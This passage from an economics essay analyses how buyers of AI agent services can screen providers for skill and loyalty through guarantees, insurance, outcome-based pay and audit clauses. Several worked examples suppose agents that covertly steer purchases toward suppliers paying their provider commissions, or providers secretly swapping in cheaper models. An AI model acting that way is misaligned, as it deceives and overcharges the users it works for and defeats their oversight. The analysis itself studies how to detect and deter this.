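| Unskilled-loyal | 100 | 83 |
| Unskilled-disloyal | 100 | 78 |

Three of the types had chosen the plain contract because it paid them more, so the buyer saves money by removing it. Providers also have more reason to avoid failure, which benefits the buyer as long as a failure costs it more than 100. The buyer can then reduce both payments by 3, to 100 for a success and nothing for a failure, without weakening this incentive. Gottlieb and Moreira's best contract has this form, although its payment for success may not be 100. All four types accept the new contract, so the buyer learns nothing about which type it has hired.

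The menu separates types, but under limited liability the buyer pays more for that than it gains. This result depends on every provider accepting the contract that remains after the buyer withdraws the plain one. In the model they all do, because they have no costs to cover and cannot lose money. Suppose instead that the plain price is only 20. A provider that took the guarantee would receive 23 and owe 100 after a failure, so it would have to pay 77 from its own funds. Gottlieb and Moreira exclude such contracts. If providers can sign them, withdrawing the plain contract drives some away. An unskilled-disloyal provider without side income would lose 2 on average, and an unskilled-loyal one would have only 3 to cover its costs. The buyer must weigh lower payments against the loss of these providers, and it may do better with a menu.

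Even when payments cannot be negative, the result can fail if minimal effort has a cost. For example, an unskilled-loyal provider that spends 90 on the job would accept the plain price of 100 but leave if its average pay fell to 83.

The model also assumes that the buyer cares only about the verifiable outcome and what it pays. But a buyer of AI services may value a successful job less when a disloyal agent did it, because the agent might have overpaid or leaked information. Such a buyer might accept the higher cost of a menu to find out which providers are loyal.

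Menus also regain their value when the buyer can see effort. In one of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples, working hard costs a strong provider 1 and gives it a two-thirds chance of success. For a weak provider, the cost is 2/3 and the chance is one-third. If the buyer can check that both work hard, it offers the strong provider 1.50 for a success and the weak one a flat 2/3. Each provider exactly covers its cost on average, and neither wants the other's contract. If effort is hidden, the weak provider could take the flat payment and do nothing. Assuming that idle providers almost never succeed, the buyer has to offer both a bonus of about 2 for success, which leaves the strong provider a rent of about 1/3.

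A buyer who can distinguish more than two outcomes may also benefit from a menu of contracts. Suppose one agent is good at finding low prices and another at arranging fast delivery, and the buyer can verify both price and delivery speed. The buyer could let each provider choose which result earns a bonus. In a three-outcome version of another example from Gottlieb and Moreira, the buyer pays each provider 1 on average under such a menu. A single contract that motivated both providers would have to reward either result and would cost 1.50.

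### Guarantees that the provider cannot honour

A guarantee screens providers only if they expect to have to pay when the agent fails. Suppose a buyer could recover only 10 from any provider. A promise to pay 100 then costs an unskilled-loyal provider 2 on average and an unskilled-disloyal one 2.50. Both accept the guarantee for the supplement of 3, as do the skilled providers, so the buyer learns nothing from their choice. To prevent this, the buyer could ask for a deposit or hold back part of the price until it has checked the work.

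A refund is easier to enforce, because the buyer can withhold the payment, but it may be too small to deter disloyalty. If the plain price is 20, guaranteeing a refund of it costs a skilled-loyal provider 0.40 on average and a skilled-disloyal one 1. A supplement between those amounts still separates the two. But if the provider can choose whether to divert, the refund deters diversion only when diverting earns less than 0.60. A payout of 100 raises that limit to 3.

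Insurance could ensure that the buyer gets paid, but it can also remove the reason for different types of provider to make different choices. If an insurer charges every provider a premium of 2.50 per job to cover the payout, every type gains 0.50 by taking the guarantee. The insurer would lose money on this policy unless nearly all its customers were skilled and loyal. A premium that matched each provider's own failure rate would lead the types to choose differently again, but the insurer would first have to tell providers apart, which is the same problem the buyer faces.

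### What a product warranty reveals

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) studies how guarantees can replace information about quality when a product's quality is hard to describe or verify but its breakdowns are easy to observe. Grossman's example is a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. A client can understand that offer much more easily than a full account of the lawyer's past cases.

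Grossman finds that a monopolist offers the same full warranty whatever the quality of its product. Suppose a product is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it breaks, and buyers dislike risk. With a warranty that pays 100, the buyer gets the same value either way and will pay 100 without knowing the failure rate. A seller whose product fails 2% of the time earns 98 on average, and one whose product fails 20% of the time earns 80. For markets with many sellers, Michael Spence broadly concluded that good sellers offer more generous warranties than bad ones.

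Suppose a seller offers a warranty that pays only 50, at a price of 98.50. The seller with the 2% failure rate would earn 97.50, less than with the full warranty, while the seller with the 20% rate would earn 88.50, which is more. Only sellers whose products fail more than 3% of the time gain from this offer. A buyer who works this out will refuse, because at those failure rates the product and its partial warranty are worth less than the price. Every seller therefore offers the full warranty, and buyers learn nothing about quality but are fully protected.

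This protection is less complete for someone who buys an AI agent's services. Grossman assumes that products differ only in how likely they are to break down, but two agents with the same failure rate may differ in how much they overpay or what they tell suppliers. If provable failures were the only harm an unskilled agent did, a full guarantee against them would make the buyer indifferent to skill, but the buyer would still care about loyalty.

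Grossman also studies statements that buyers can easily check after the sale. If a seller guarantees that a box contains at least six apples, buyers should assume it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Similarly, a provider that accepts no commissions could guarantee in writing that it takes none, and buyers should suspect any provider that won't. The argument fails if false statements are hard to expose, because a provider with secret commissions could then sign the same guarantee.

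### Coverage that does not rise with quality

When contracts differ in more than the guarantee, the size of the guarantee may be a poor guide to who chose it. Matthews and Moore (1987), in *Monopoly Provision of Quality and Warranties*, study a monopolist that offers products with different qualities, warranties and prices to customers who differ in how much they want the product. The customers who want it most pay the most and bring in the most profit, but they may get lower quality or less warranty coverage than others. In simpler models, customers who want the product more always get higher quality.

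Matthews and Moore also identify conditions that restore the usual order. Coverage rises with keenness if customers' tolerance for risk is a concave function of their wealth. If wealth doesn't affect their tolerance for risk, quality also rises with keenness.

A buyer who offers AI providers different jobs as well as different guarantees should be equally cautious. A highly skilled provider might take a difficult job on which its agent fails 10% of the time and refuse any guarantee, while a weaker one might take a routine job with a 1% failure rate and guarantee it fully. The buyer learns more by comparing providers that chose between contracts with and without a guarantee for the same job.

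### Failures that the buyer causes

An agent may also fail because the buyer gave it vague instructions. *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard* (Lutz 1988) adapts Grossman's model to products whose breakdowns depend partly on how carefully the customer uses them. Neither the seller nor a court can observe this care, so the warranty cannot require it. *Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties* (Tan 1988) studies a related problem in which customers also differ from one another.

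Suppose each failure by an AI agent costs the buyer 100. Writing clear instructions costs the buyer 3 in staff time and reduces a skilled-loyal agent's failure rate from 6% to 2%. Without a guarantee, the buyer writes them because they reduce its expected loss by 4. With a guarantee that pays 100, the buyer loses nothing when the agent fails, so it doesn't write them. The skilled-loyal provider then expects to pay out 6 and refuses the guarantee at a supplement of 3.

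The buyer can avoid this problem by accepting a payout of 25. A failure would still cost it 75, so clear instructions would save it 3, just enough to cover the staff time. If a skilled-disloyal agent with clear instructions fails 5% of the time, the smaller guarantee costs its provider 1.25 and a skilled-loyal agent's provider 0.50. The buyer can still separate the two providers with a supplement between those amounts. However, the smaller guarantee gives the buyer less protection against disloyalty, because it deters a provider from diverting business only if doing so would earn it less than 0.75.

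### Purchase protection

In April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, a future benefit for customers who let AI agents buy things with their cards. The terms in *The next generation of commerce* (American Express, 2026) cover purchases that deviate from an instruction the customer has authenticated. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it that instruction. The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. Eligible claims include the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error.

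These terms would probably not cover a disloyal but adequate deal. In the first section's retail example, the agent found the item for $425 but bought it for $450. That purchase isn't an eligible error, because it stayed within the user's $500 limit. If the user had asked for the "best" deal, the claim could still fail, because American Express gives "best" as an example of a subjective instruction it may be unable to verify. A limit of $430 would have made the purchase an error, but a user who doesn't know about the $425 offer has no reason to choose that limit.

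The emphasis on verifiable instructions does help with careless buyers, because a customer who wants protection has a reason to be specific. According to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026), American Express is also developing a system to check a purchase against the customer's intent before the agent pays. This could prevent wrong orders, but a $450 purchase would pass if the limit was $500.

The protection also does little to screen providers, because the card company, not the provider, promises to pay the customer. When Fortune (2026) asked about the cost of covering AI errors, the American Express executive Luke Gebb replied that agents would improve and that customers' confidence would bring the company more transactions. A provider that doesn't pay for errors can register an agent that fails 25% of the time as easily as one that fails 2% of the time. Grossman similarly says that sellers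 should provide insurance themselves, so that its terms vary with the quality of what they sell. American Express could still discourage bad agents by refusing to register them, and it reserves the right to limit or suspend purchases by agents.

Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that ChatGPT Wallet is the first service to use the company's new tools for AI agents. It reached some ChatGPT Pro subscribers in November 2026 and began to reach Plus subscribers in December. Users confirm every purchase, so they can reject the wrong item or an excessive price, but they can't tell that the agent passed over a cheaper offer unless they know about that offer.

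### Insurance for AI agents

Businesses can insure against some failures of AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe policies that cover invented information, data leaks, intellectual property infringement and reputational damage, with limits of up to $50 million. They consider these policies expensive and often narrow. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the market. Some AI sellers also promise to cover certain losses themselves, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites a 2023 commitment by Microsoft.

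Most insurance for AI agents is still implicit, according to Trout and colleagues. Older policies for cyber incidents or professional liability may cover an agent's errors without mentioning AI, which leaves insurers and customers to argue over claims. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has allowed US insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A business that relied on such a policy may have lost cover it thought it had.

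The failures that Trout and colleagues list for the new policies do not include an agent buying a suitable product at an inflated price. The $450 purchase involves no invented facts, leaked data or infringement. A customer who discovered the commission might sue, and a liability policy might cover the provider's legal costs, depending on its wording. But that would protect the disloyal provider, after the customer had found proof.

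Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers base premiums partly on tests of the agent's performance and on the safeguards around it. If insurers did this accurately, unskilled providers would pay more, so a guarantee backed by insurance could still screen for skill. To screen for loyalty as well, insurers would need tests that detect steering and policies that pay out when steering occurs.

They also suggest excluding losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, because three companies supply more than 80% of the market and one fault could produce claims from many businesses at once. Buyers could then go uncompensated if a model's fault causes thousands of agents to fail on the same day, because a small provider may be unable to honour its guarantees and its insurer may not have to pay.

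### Payment by outcome

A buyer with enough bargaining power could refuse to pay unless the agent succeeds, as in Gottlieb and Moreira's single contract. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) design such contracts for providers that might secretly use a cheaper model, and show that unreliable evaluation makes the contracts expensive. Suppose a better model costs the provider 1 more and raises the chance of a good evaluation from 50% to 90%. A bonus of 2.50 for a good evaluation would make the provider use the better model, at an average cost to the buyer of 2.25. If noise in the evaluation reduces the 90% to 70%, the bonus must rise to 5 and the average cost rises to 3.50.

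To limit this cost, Saig and colleagues let the buyer make a cheap first check and then decide whether to pay for a better one. They tested the idea on benchmark data for three OpenAI models, assuming that a good answer is worth $2 to the buyer. Under the best contract, the buyer pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking further. The buyer compares a short answer with a reference answer and pays $0.47 if the short answer is judged better. The buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best alternative without a second check.

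Such a contract rewards quality that an evaluator can see. An agent could write an excellent product comparison and still recommend the supplier that pays its provider, so the buyer must tie payment to an outcome that disloyalty makes worse. In the packaging example, if the buyer paid a fixed fee for any signed contract, the provider would earn the same amount whether the agent agreed to $92,000 or $100,000. If the fee were 10% of any saving below $104,000, the provider would earn $1,200 at the lower price and $400 at the higher one. The provider would then lose $800 by diverting the contract, which would deter it if the supplier's commission were smaller.

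The buyer could apply this fee without proving disloyalty, because the price is in the contract. But it still could not tell from a low fee whether the agent lacked skill or loyalty. To find out, it would need evidence such as the agent's record of offers received or the agent provider's agreements with suppliers, which it could obtain through a right to audit.

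## Audit access and other terms that are costly to accept

A right to audit can help a buyer in two ways. Suppose the shopping agent that bought a $450 item after finding it for $425 had to keep a log of every offer. The buyer could read the log, see the cheaper offer and ask why the agent passed it over. This works even if every provider agrees to be audited. The buyer might also learn whether a provider is loyal before the agent starts work. If loyal providers will open their logs for a small extra fee and disloyal ones would rather lose the contract, the buyer can tell them apart by whether they agree to the audit. The buyer then rarely has to read a log, as long as providers expect that it might.

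Other contract terms also burden the provider, and each could serve either purpose.

| Term | What the buyer may learn by using it | Who probably finds it most costly |
|---|---|---|
| Open logs | Which offers the agent saw and what it told suppliers | Providers that steer purchases or have valuable methods |
| Outside audit | Whether suppliers pay the provider | Providers with side deals or confidential contracts |
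| Ban on commissions | Little, unless the buyer can check compliance | Providers with large commissions |
| Exclusivity | Little | Providers with many other customers |
| Delayed payment | Whether problems appear before the buyer pays | Providers short of cash |

Providers want compensation for accepting a burdensome term, even when the buyer uses it only to screen. *Costly Multidimensional Screening* (Yang, 2025) studies when such screening is worth the cost.

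### Open logs as a screen for skill

The two jobs in the first section are one unit and three units in size. Each unit costs a skilled provider 2 and an unskilled provider 4, and is worth 5 to the buyer. If half of the providers are skilled, the small job isn't worth offering because of the rent it leaves skilled providers.

The buyer could try to deter skilled providers from taking the small job by requiring whoever takes it to open their logs. The table shows the result for different costs of opening the logs. The small job pays just enough for an unskilled provider to accept, and the large job pays just enough to keep a skilled provider from switching to the small one.

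| Small job | Cost of open logs (skilled, unskilled) | Pay for small job | Pay for large job | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered | – | – | 6 | 4.50 |
| No open logs | – | 4 | 8 | 4.00 |
| Open logs | 2.5, 0.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Open logs | 1, 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 4.00 |
| Open logs | 0.5, 2.5 | 6.5 | 10 | 1.75 |

Requiring providers to open their logs on the small job saves the buyer more than it costs if skilled providers have much more to hide than unskilled ones. A skilled provider would then gain nothing by taking the small job, so the buyer can hire unskilled providers without paying the skilled ones a rent. The requirement backfires if skilled providers lose little by opening their logs, because the buyer has to compensate unskilled providers for opening theirs, and that payment makes the small job even more tempting to skilled ones.

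The buyer could instead require open logs with the large job, but this doesn't help either if openness costs skilled providers little. The requirement would discourage unskilled providers from taking the large job, but they would already lose 6 on it. The buyer would pay skilled providers an extra 0.5 for nothing.

### Yang's theorem

Yang's model generalises this example. A contract has a productive part (such as an amount of work), one or more burdens, and a payment. The provider's total cost is the cost of the work plus the cost of the burdens. Burdens are wasteful, meaning that each one costs every type of provider at least as much as it directly benefits the buyer. The model therefore excludes an audit that costs a provider 1 and lets the buyer recover 3 in overcharges. The buyer may want such an audit regardless of what it reveals about types.

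Let θᴬ measure how much a provider likes the productive part and θᴮ how easily it bears the burden. Yang calls the two positively correlated if, for any two levels of θᴬ and any threshold z,

Pr(θᴮ > z, given the higher θᴬ) ≥ Pr(θᴮ > z, given the lower θᴬ).

Providers that find the work cheaper also tend to find the burden lighter, whatever threshold separates light from heavy. If θᴮ has several components, the average of every function that increases with those components must be at least as high when θᴬ is higher.

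This differs from the correlation φ between skill and loyalty. The two have the same sign if skill alone determines the cost of the work and loyalty alone determines the cost of the burden, as with the inspections in the fourth section's menu. But if opening the logs would expose valuable methods, it may cost skilled providers the most, even in a market where most of them are loyal.

By Theorem 1, when the correlation is positive or zero, some menu without burdens is at least as good for the buyer as any menu with them. If the burdens are strictly wasteful, no optimal menu includes them. The theorem requires what Yang calls the surplus condition: if extra work by one type of provider creates value for the buyer and provider combined, the same work must also do so when done by any type that finds it easier.

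Proposition 1 is a partial converse. If providers that like the work more tend to find some burden heavier, then for some preferences, though not necessarily all, every menu without burdens does worse than some menu with them. In the fourth row of the table, the correlation is negative but too weak to help, since the burden of open logs is 1 for skilled providers and 0.5 for unskilled ones. Changing the size of the small job would not make the requirement worthwhile at those levels.

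Yang illustrates both results with an insurer. Half of its customers are low-risk, value insurance at 2 and cost nothing to insure. The other half are high-risk, value it at 3 and cost 2.5 to insure. Selling to everyone at 2 earns a profit of 0.75 per customer. If customers have to climb stairs to buy, and only high-risk customers find this hard, the insurer can sell to low-risk customers alone and earn 1. A queue that only low-risk customers dislike cannot raise profit above 0.75.

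Delay can serve the same purpose as the stairs. In an example from Yang (2022), an earlier version of the paper, the customers who value a product most are also the least patient. Adding a cheaper option with late delivery raises the seller's revenue per customer from 0.5 to 0.625. Similarly, a buyer of AI services could pay promptly for large jobs and late for small ones if skilled providers mind waiting more than unskilled ones do.

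### Why the theorem holds

The proof distinguishes downward from upward deviations. In a downward deviation, a provider with low costs takes a contract meant for one with high costs, as when a skilled provider takes the small job. An upward deviation is the reverse.

The buyer can take any menu that contains burdens, remove them, and cut each payment by what the burden cost the provider that chose the contract. Every provider that keeps its contract then earns as much as before, and the buyer no longer pays for the waste. In the last row of the table, this lowers the pay for the small job from 6.5 to 4. A skilled provider that took this job would have earned 4 with open logs and would now earn 2, because it loses more pay than it saves on the logs. Under positive correlation, removing burdens therefore never makes a downward deviation more attractive.

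It can make upward deviations more attractive, but Yang proves that the buyer can ignore them when the surplus condition holds. With two types, the buyer gives the skilled provider the most valuable amount of work and the unskilled provider no more than that. By single crossing, the extra pay that just satisfies the skilled provider is too little to tempt the unskilled one to take the same contract.

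With more types, the best menu never gives a weaker provider more work than a stronger one, even if the buyer ignores upward deviations. If a menu gave a middling provider a smaller job than a weaker one, stronger providers would be tempted by the weaker provider's job, so the buyer could enlarge the middling provider's job without paying the stronger ones more rent. If this isn't worthwhile, the extra work creates no value with the middling provider and, by the surplus condition, none with the weaker provider either. The buyer then gains by shrinking the weaker provider's job, which also reduces the stronger providers' rents.

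The argument so far assumes that a provider's cost of work exactly determines its cost of the burden. To cover looser correlations, Yang supposes the buyer learns each provider's rank in tolerance for the burden among providers with the same cost of work. At each rank, the two costs move together, so the earlier argument applies. The best menu contains no burdens and is the same at every rank, so a buyer who doesn't know the ranks can use it too.

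### How much heavier the burden must be

Later work gives sharper tests of whether a burden is worth using when the correlation is negative. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Bundling* (2022) considers a seller whose keenest customers mind a burden most. Under some regularity conditions, the burden is worth using if and only if an exemption from it, sold at its most profitable price, would attract fewer buyers than the seller's best-selling quality would.

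*Screening Frontiers* (Yang, 2026) finds a similar requirement for a government that can combine taxes with an ordeal such as paperwork. The ordeal must be a greater burden for people with higher ability. It must also make people's decision to work respond more strongly to a small tax cut, or its waste will outweigh its value for screening.

These tests require the buyer to know who finds the burden costly. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) shows why that matters in a simpler setting, where people can obtain a scarce good by queuing. It finds that giving out the good at random, with no queue, can be best if the designer doesn't know how willingness to wait relates to the cost of waiting.

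Some terms also do not fit Yang's assumption that the costs of work and burden add up. Tokarski (2025), in *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, separates tolls, such as queues and paperwork, from damages, such as delays and restrictions on use, which hurt people more the more they value the good. Paperwork for an audit may be equally burdensome for a provider on any job, so it resembles a toll. Late payment hurts more when the fee is larger, so it is closer to a damage. In Tokarski's model, a designer who maximises welfare never gains from damaging a good if people differ only in how much they value it.

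### When burdens pay despite positive correlation

Yang's theorem assumes a single buyer. If several buyers compete for providers, they bid up the pay for skilled work until unskilled providers want the skilled providers' contracts. The buyers then need to prevent these upward deviations, and they can do so by adding a burden that skilled providers find light, such as the degree in the first section's education example. Yang (2022) proves that such burdens appear in a competitive labour market of this kind. A large firm with little competition may therefore have less reason to demand burdensome certificates than many small buyers competing for the same agents.

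The surplus condition can also fail, and disloyalty is a likely cause. Suppose all providers are skilled. Half are loyal and have a cost of 2 per unit of work. The other half are disloyal and receive a commission that lowers their net cost to 1, but their work is worth nothing to the buyer. Extra work then creates value if the provider is loyal and destroys it if the provider is disloyal, even though disloyal providers have the lower net cost.

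If the buyer offers only the large job at 6, both types accept. The buyer gains 9 from a loyal provider and loses 6 to a disloyal one, an average gain of 1.5. If the buyer also offers a one-unit job that pays 4, but late, waiting costs a loyal provider 2 and a disloyal one nothing, because the disloyal one can live on its commissions. The disloyal provider earns 3 on either job, so by the usual convention for ties it takes the small one. The loyal provider would earn nothing from the small job and stays with the large one. The buyer's average gain rises to 2.5.

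Late payment lets the buyer offer a menu that gives the disloyal provider the smaller job, which single crossing would otherwise rule out. The buyer in effect pays disloyal providers to do less. The buyer would do better to exclude them, but cannot here because they would accept any job a loyal provider would.

### A buyer who cares about loyalty itself

In Yang's model, the value of the work to the buyer can depend on the trait that determines the provider's cost of work. The insurer, for example, cares about risk, which also determines how much customers want insurance. But the work's value cannot depend on the trait that determines the cost of the burden. This condition usually fails for a buyer of AI services, who wants loyalty for its own sake and uses audits because disloyal providers find them costly.

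Suppose φ is 0.6, so four in five skilled providers are loyal. The large job costs any skilled provider 6. It is worth 15 to the buyer if the agent is loyal and 1 if it is not. As before, an inspection costs a loyal provider 1 and a disloyal one 3.

| Contract for the large job | Skilled providers that accept | Buyer's gain per skilled provider |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 6, no inspection | All | 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.2 |
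| Pays 7, one inspection | Loyal only | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |

Unskilled providers decline both contracts because the job would cost them 12. The buyer gains from the inspection on balance, even though the correlation is positive in Yang's sense, because the inspection costs the buyer 1 for each loyal provider and saves 5 for each disloyal one. If the buyer did not care about loyalty, all skilled providers would be worth 15, and the inspection would reduce the buyer's gain from 9 to 6.4, as the theorem implies.

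The last step of the proof fails. Among skilled providers, the loyal ones bear inspections most easily, so the buyer can now infer from a provider's rank how much its work is worth, and the best menu is no longer the same at every rank. If skill and loyalty always went together, rank would add nothing to what the buyer could infer from skill, and the theorem would apply again as long as the surplus condition held.

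Part of the theorem's advice still applies in the other cases. When openness is a small burden for skilled providers and the surplus condition holds for the work itself, price and job size are enough to sort providers by skill. An audit clause is then justified only if its effect on disloyalty outweighs the burden it adds.

The two aims can conflict. In the earlier example where open logs paid for themselves, the buyer required them only with the small job. That sorts providers by skill at the lowest cost. But if skilled providers dislike open logs because they take commissions, the buyer has given its largest job to disloyal agents and agreed not to inspect their logs.

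### Honest reasons to refuse an audit

A loyal provider may also refuse an audit. A competitor could use its logs to copy how its agent negotiates, or the logs may contain other customers' data that the provider has promised to keep private. Skilled providers may have the most valuable methods and the most customers, so an audit clause could drive away some of the best agents.

Suppose that in the previous example, a quarter of the skilled-loyal providers have trade secrets that raise their cost of an inspection from 1 to 4. These providers now refuse the inspected contract at 7, and the buyer's gain falls from 6.4 to 4.8. Raising the pay to 10 would attract them, but it would also attract disloyal providers, who accept at 9. If the buyer keeps the inspected contract at 7 and offers an uninspected one at 6 to providers that refuse it, its gain recovers only to 5.6. The buyer does best to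 drop the inspection, which gives it a gain of 6.2.

In this example, accepting the inspection still proves that a provider is loyal, but a refusal leaves its loyalty uncertain. Of every 100 skilled providers, 20 refuse because they have secrets and 20 because they are disloyal, so a refusal lowers the chance that a provider is loyal from 80% to 50%. Where disloyalty is more common, a provider that refuses is more likely to be disloyal. If φ is −0.6 and a quarter of the loyal providers again have secrets, only about 6% of the providers that refuse are loyal.

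A buyer can make refusals more informative by reducing what it costs loyal providers to accept. It could ask only for logs of its own jobs, or let an independent auditor examine the provider's accounts and report only whether suppliers pay the provider. If this brought the cost for providers with trade secrets back down to 1, the buyer's gain would return to 6.4. But the narrower audit must still be able to expose disloyal providers. If a disloyal provider can route its commissions through an affiliate that the auditor isn't allowed to examine, the audit may cost it no more than it costs a loyal provider, and both will accept.

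## Skill and loyalty among officials, employees and insured customers

How much a buyer should infer from a refused audit depends on the correlation between skill and loyalty, which the examples so far have assumed. Economists and political scientists have studied similar pairs of traits in people. Some have explained why able subordinates might be less loyal, and others have measured ability alongside honesty or public spirit among applicants for public jobs.

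### Why a weak ruler hires a mediocre adviser

The political scientist Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011), a ruler chooses a vizier, or chief adviser, who may side with a rival. A competent vizier is better at judging when betrayal will succeed, which makes him more dangerous. Weak rulers therefore hire mediocre viziers, who stay loyal.

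*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) uses a later version of the model. A ruler challenged by a rival is vulnerable with probability q and otherwise safe. A costly defence always keeps the ruler in power, but a vulnerable ruler without it falls. The ruler cannot tell whether the danger is real and relies on the adviser, who always notices real danger. When there is none, an adviser of competence c recognises this with probability c and otherwise sees danger by mistake. The adviser also learns what reward, R, the rival would give for betrayal, and then recommends either the defence or doing nothing.

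An honest adviser earns a wage w. An adviser who sees danger and hides it receives R if the ruler falls and a punishment π if the ruler turns out to have been safe. When the adviser sees danger, the probability that it is real is

p = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c)),

and betrayal pays if pR − (1 − p)π is greater than w. The more competent the adviser, the higher p is and the smaller the reward needed. Suppose q is 0.2, w is 1 and π is 4. A fully competent adviser (c = 1) betrays the ruler for any reward above 1. A mediocre one (c = 0.5) is right about danger only a third of the time and needs a reward above 11.

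If rewards are exponentially distributed with a mean of 5, the competent adviser betrays a vulnerable ruler 82% of the time and the mediocre one 11%. But the mediocre adviser's false alarms lead the ruler to pay for unnecessary defences. The table shows the ruler's expected cost per challenge, excluding the adviser's pay, if a defence costs 1.

| Ruler's position | Competent adviser | Mediocre adviser |
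|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable 20% of the time, losing power costs 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Vulnerable 30% of the time, losing power costs 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Vulnerable 20% of the time, losing power costs 5 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Only the first ruler should hire the competent adviser, because the second is weaker and the third has more to lose. In the 2023 model, repressing opponents gives a ruler more to lose, because he can expect the same treatment after a defeat. Such rulers choose worse advisers and make worse decisions.

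In this model, able advisers betray more often than mediocre ones because they can tell when betrayal is safe. No adviser is loyal by nature, and both types face the same temptations on average because the rival's offer doesn't depend on competence.

The dangerous skill here is judgment about the ruler's own position. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar result for skill at a separate task, such as economic policy. Each subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and may be hired by the next ruler if the current one falls. Suppose a job at court is worth 10, and a new ruler rehires 60% of competent subordinates but only 20% of incompetent ones. When the ruler falls, a competent subordinate loses 4 on average and an incompetent one loses 8, so the incompetent one has twice as much reason to protect the ruler.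 Zakharov concludes that dictators who care about economic performance hire more competent subordinates and lose power sooner.

Egorov and Sonin cite four empirical studies that confirm the trade-off between skill and loyalty in authoritarian regimes. Ordinary employers rarely face the risk of a coup, however, and recruitment experiments have produced more varied results.

### What better terms attract

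An employer who improves the terms of a job may attract more capable applicants, more selfish ones, or both. Three field experiments tested this by randomly varying how employers advertised public-service jobs. All three measured public spirit, which is only a rough proxy for loyalty, since a person can care about a community and still serve an employer badly.

In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) studied a drive to hire 350 community development agents for poor and violent regions of Mexico. The details below come from *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers. The programme advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos at 65 recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others. All 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that included an IQ test and questions about compassion, social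 justice and interest in policymaking. Applicants at the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and 0.09 higher on an index of public service motivation, and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs.

In Mexico, higher pay attracted applicants with slightly more of both traits. The evidence on motivation is weaker than the evidence on ability, because applicants can exaggerate their compassion but not their IQ, and higher pay gives them more reason to exaggerate. The study did not follow the recruits to see how well they worked.

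Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, did follow them. When Zambia's government recruited health workers for remote villages in 2010, posters in half of 48 districts advertised a chance to "boost your career", and those in the other half read "Want to serve your community?" Neither poster mentioned pay. The researchers measured ability by school exam scores, and public spirit by asking applicants whether they expected to stay in the community and how much they thought its interests overlapped with their own.

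| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score of applicants interviewed | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exam score of people hired | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Public spirit of applicants interviewed | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Public spirit of people hired | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted abler applicants who were, on average, slightly less public-spirited, though the difference in public spirit was not statistically significant. Local panels then hired mostly from the ablest applicants, and the difference in public spirit disappeared among those hired. Everyone trained together for a year and learned of the same career prospects, so any later difference in performance should come from who had applied. Over 18 months, workers recruited with the career poster made 29% more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25% in the areas they served.

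Ashraf and colleagues explain why the most able applicants can be public-spirited even if ability and public spirit are unrelated in the population. Able people have better alternatives, so they apply only if they care about the work. Suppose half the people at each ability level are committed, meaning they value the work itself at 3 on top of the pay.

| Ability | Value of the best alternative | Who applies if the job pays 5 | Who applies if the job pays 8 |
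|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | Everyone | Everyone |
| Middle | 7 | Only the committed | Everyone |
| High | 10 | Nobody | Only the committed |

If the three groups are the same size, raising the pay from 5 to 8 lowers the share of committed applicants from 67% to 60%. An employer who hires at random therefore gets abler but less committed workers at the higher wage. An employer who hires only the ablest applicants gets committed people at either wage, and abler ones at the higher wage. At a wage of 5, the correlation between ability and commitment among applicants is 0.5. Selection makes it positive because able people who aren't committed don't apply, whereas in the packaging market selection made the correlation negative because buyers dropped agents that lacked both traits.

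The Zambian data are consistent with this account. Top-ranked applicants had about the same level of public spirit under either poster, while lower-ranked applicants had less of it under the career poster. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out other patterns.

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found a clear loss in an experiment in Uganda with BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation. BRAC was recruiting women to give health advice and sell household goods in their villages. Actual earnings varied widely, so it could truthfully advertise different figures. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, some of the 4,863 potential candidates read that they could earn up to 200,000 shillings (about $59) a month, and others that they would earn at least 7,000. Vacancies advertised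 with the high figure attracted about three applicants each, and those with the low figure attracted about two.

The extra applicants were less public-spirited. An earlier version of the study, in Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), reports that women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the high figure, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to apply. When invited to donate privately to a public health charity, recruits who had seen the high figure gave 55% less, and they were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some probably left because they earned less than they had expected, but the effect on quitting shrank by 40% once Deserranno accounted for public spirit.

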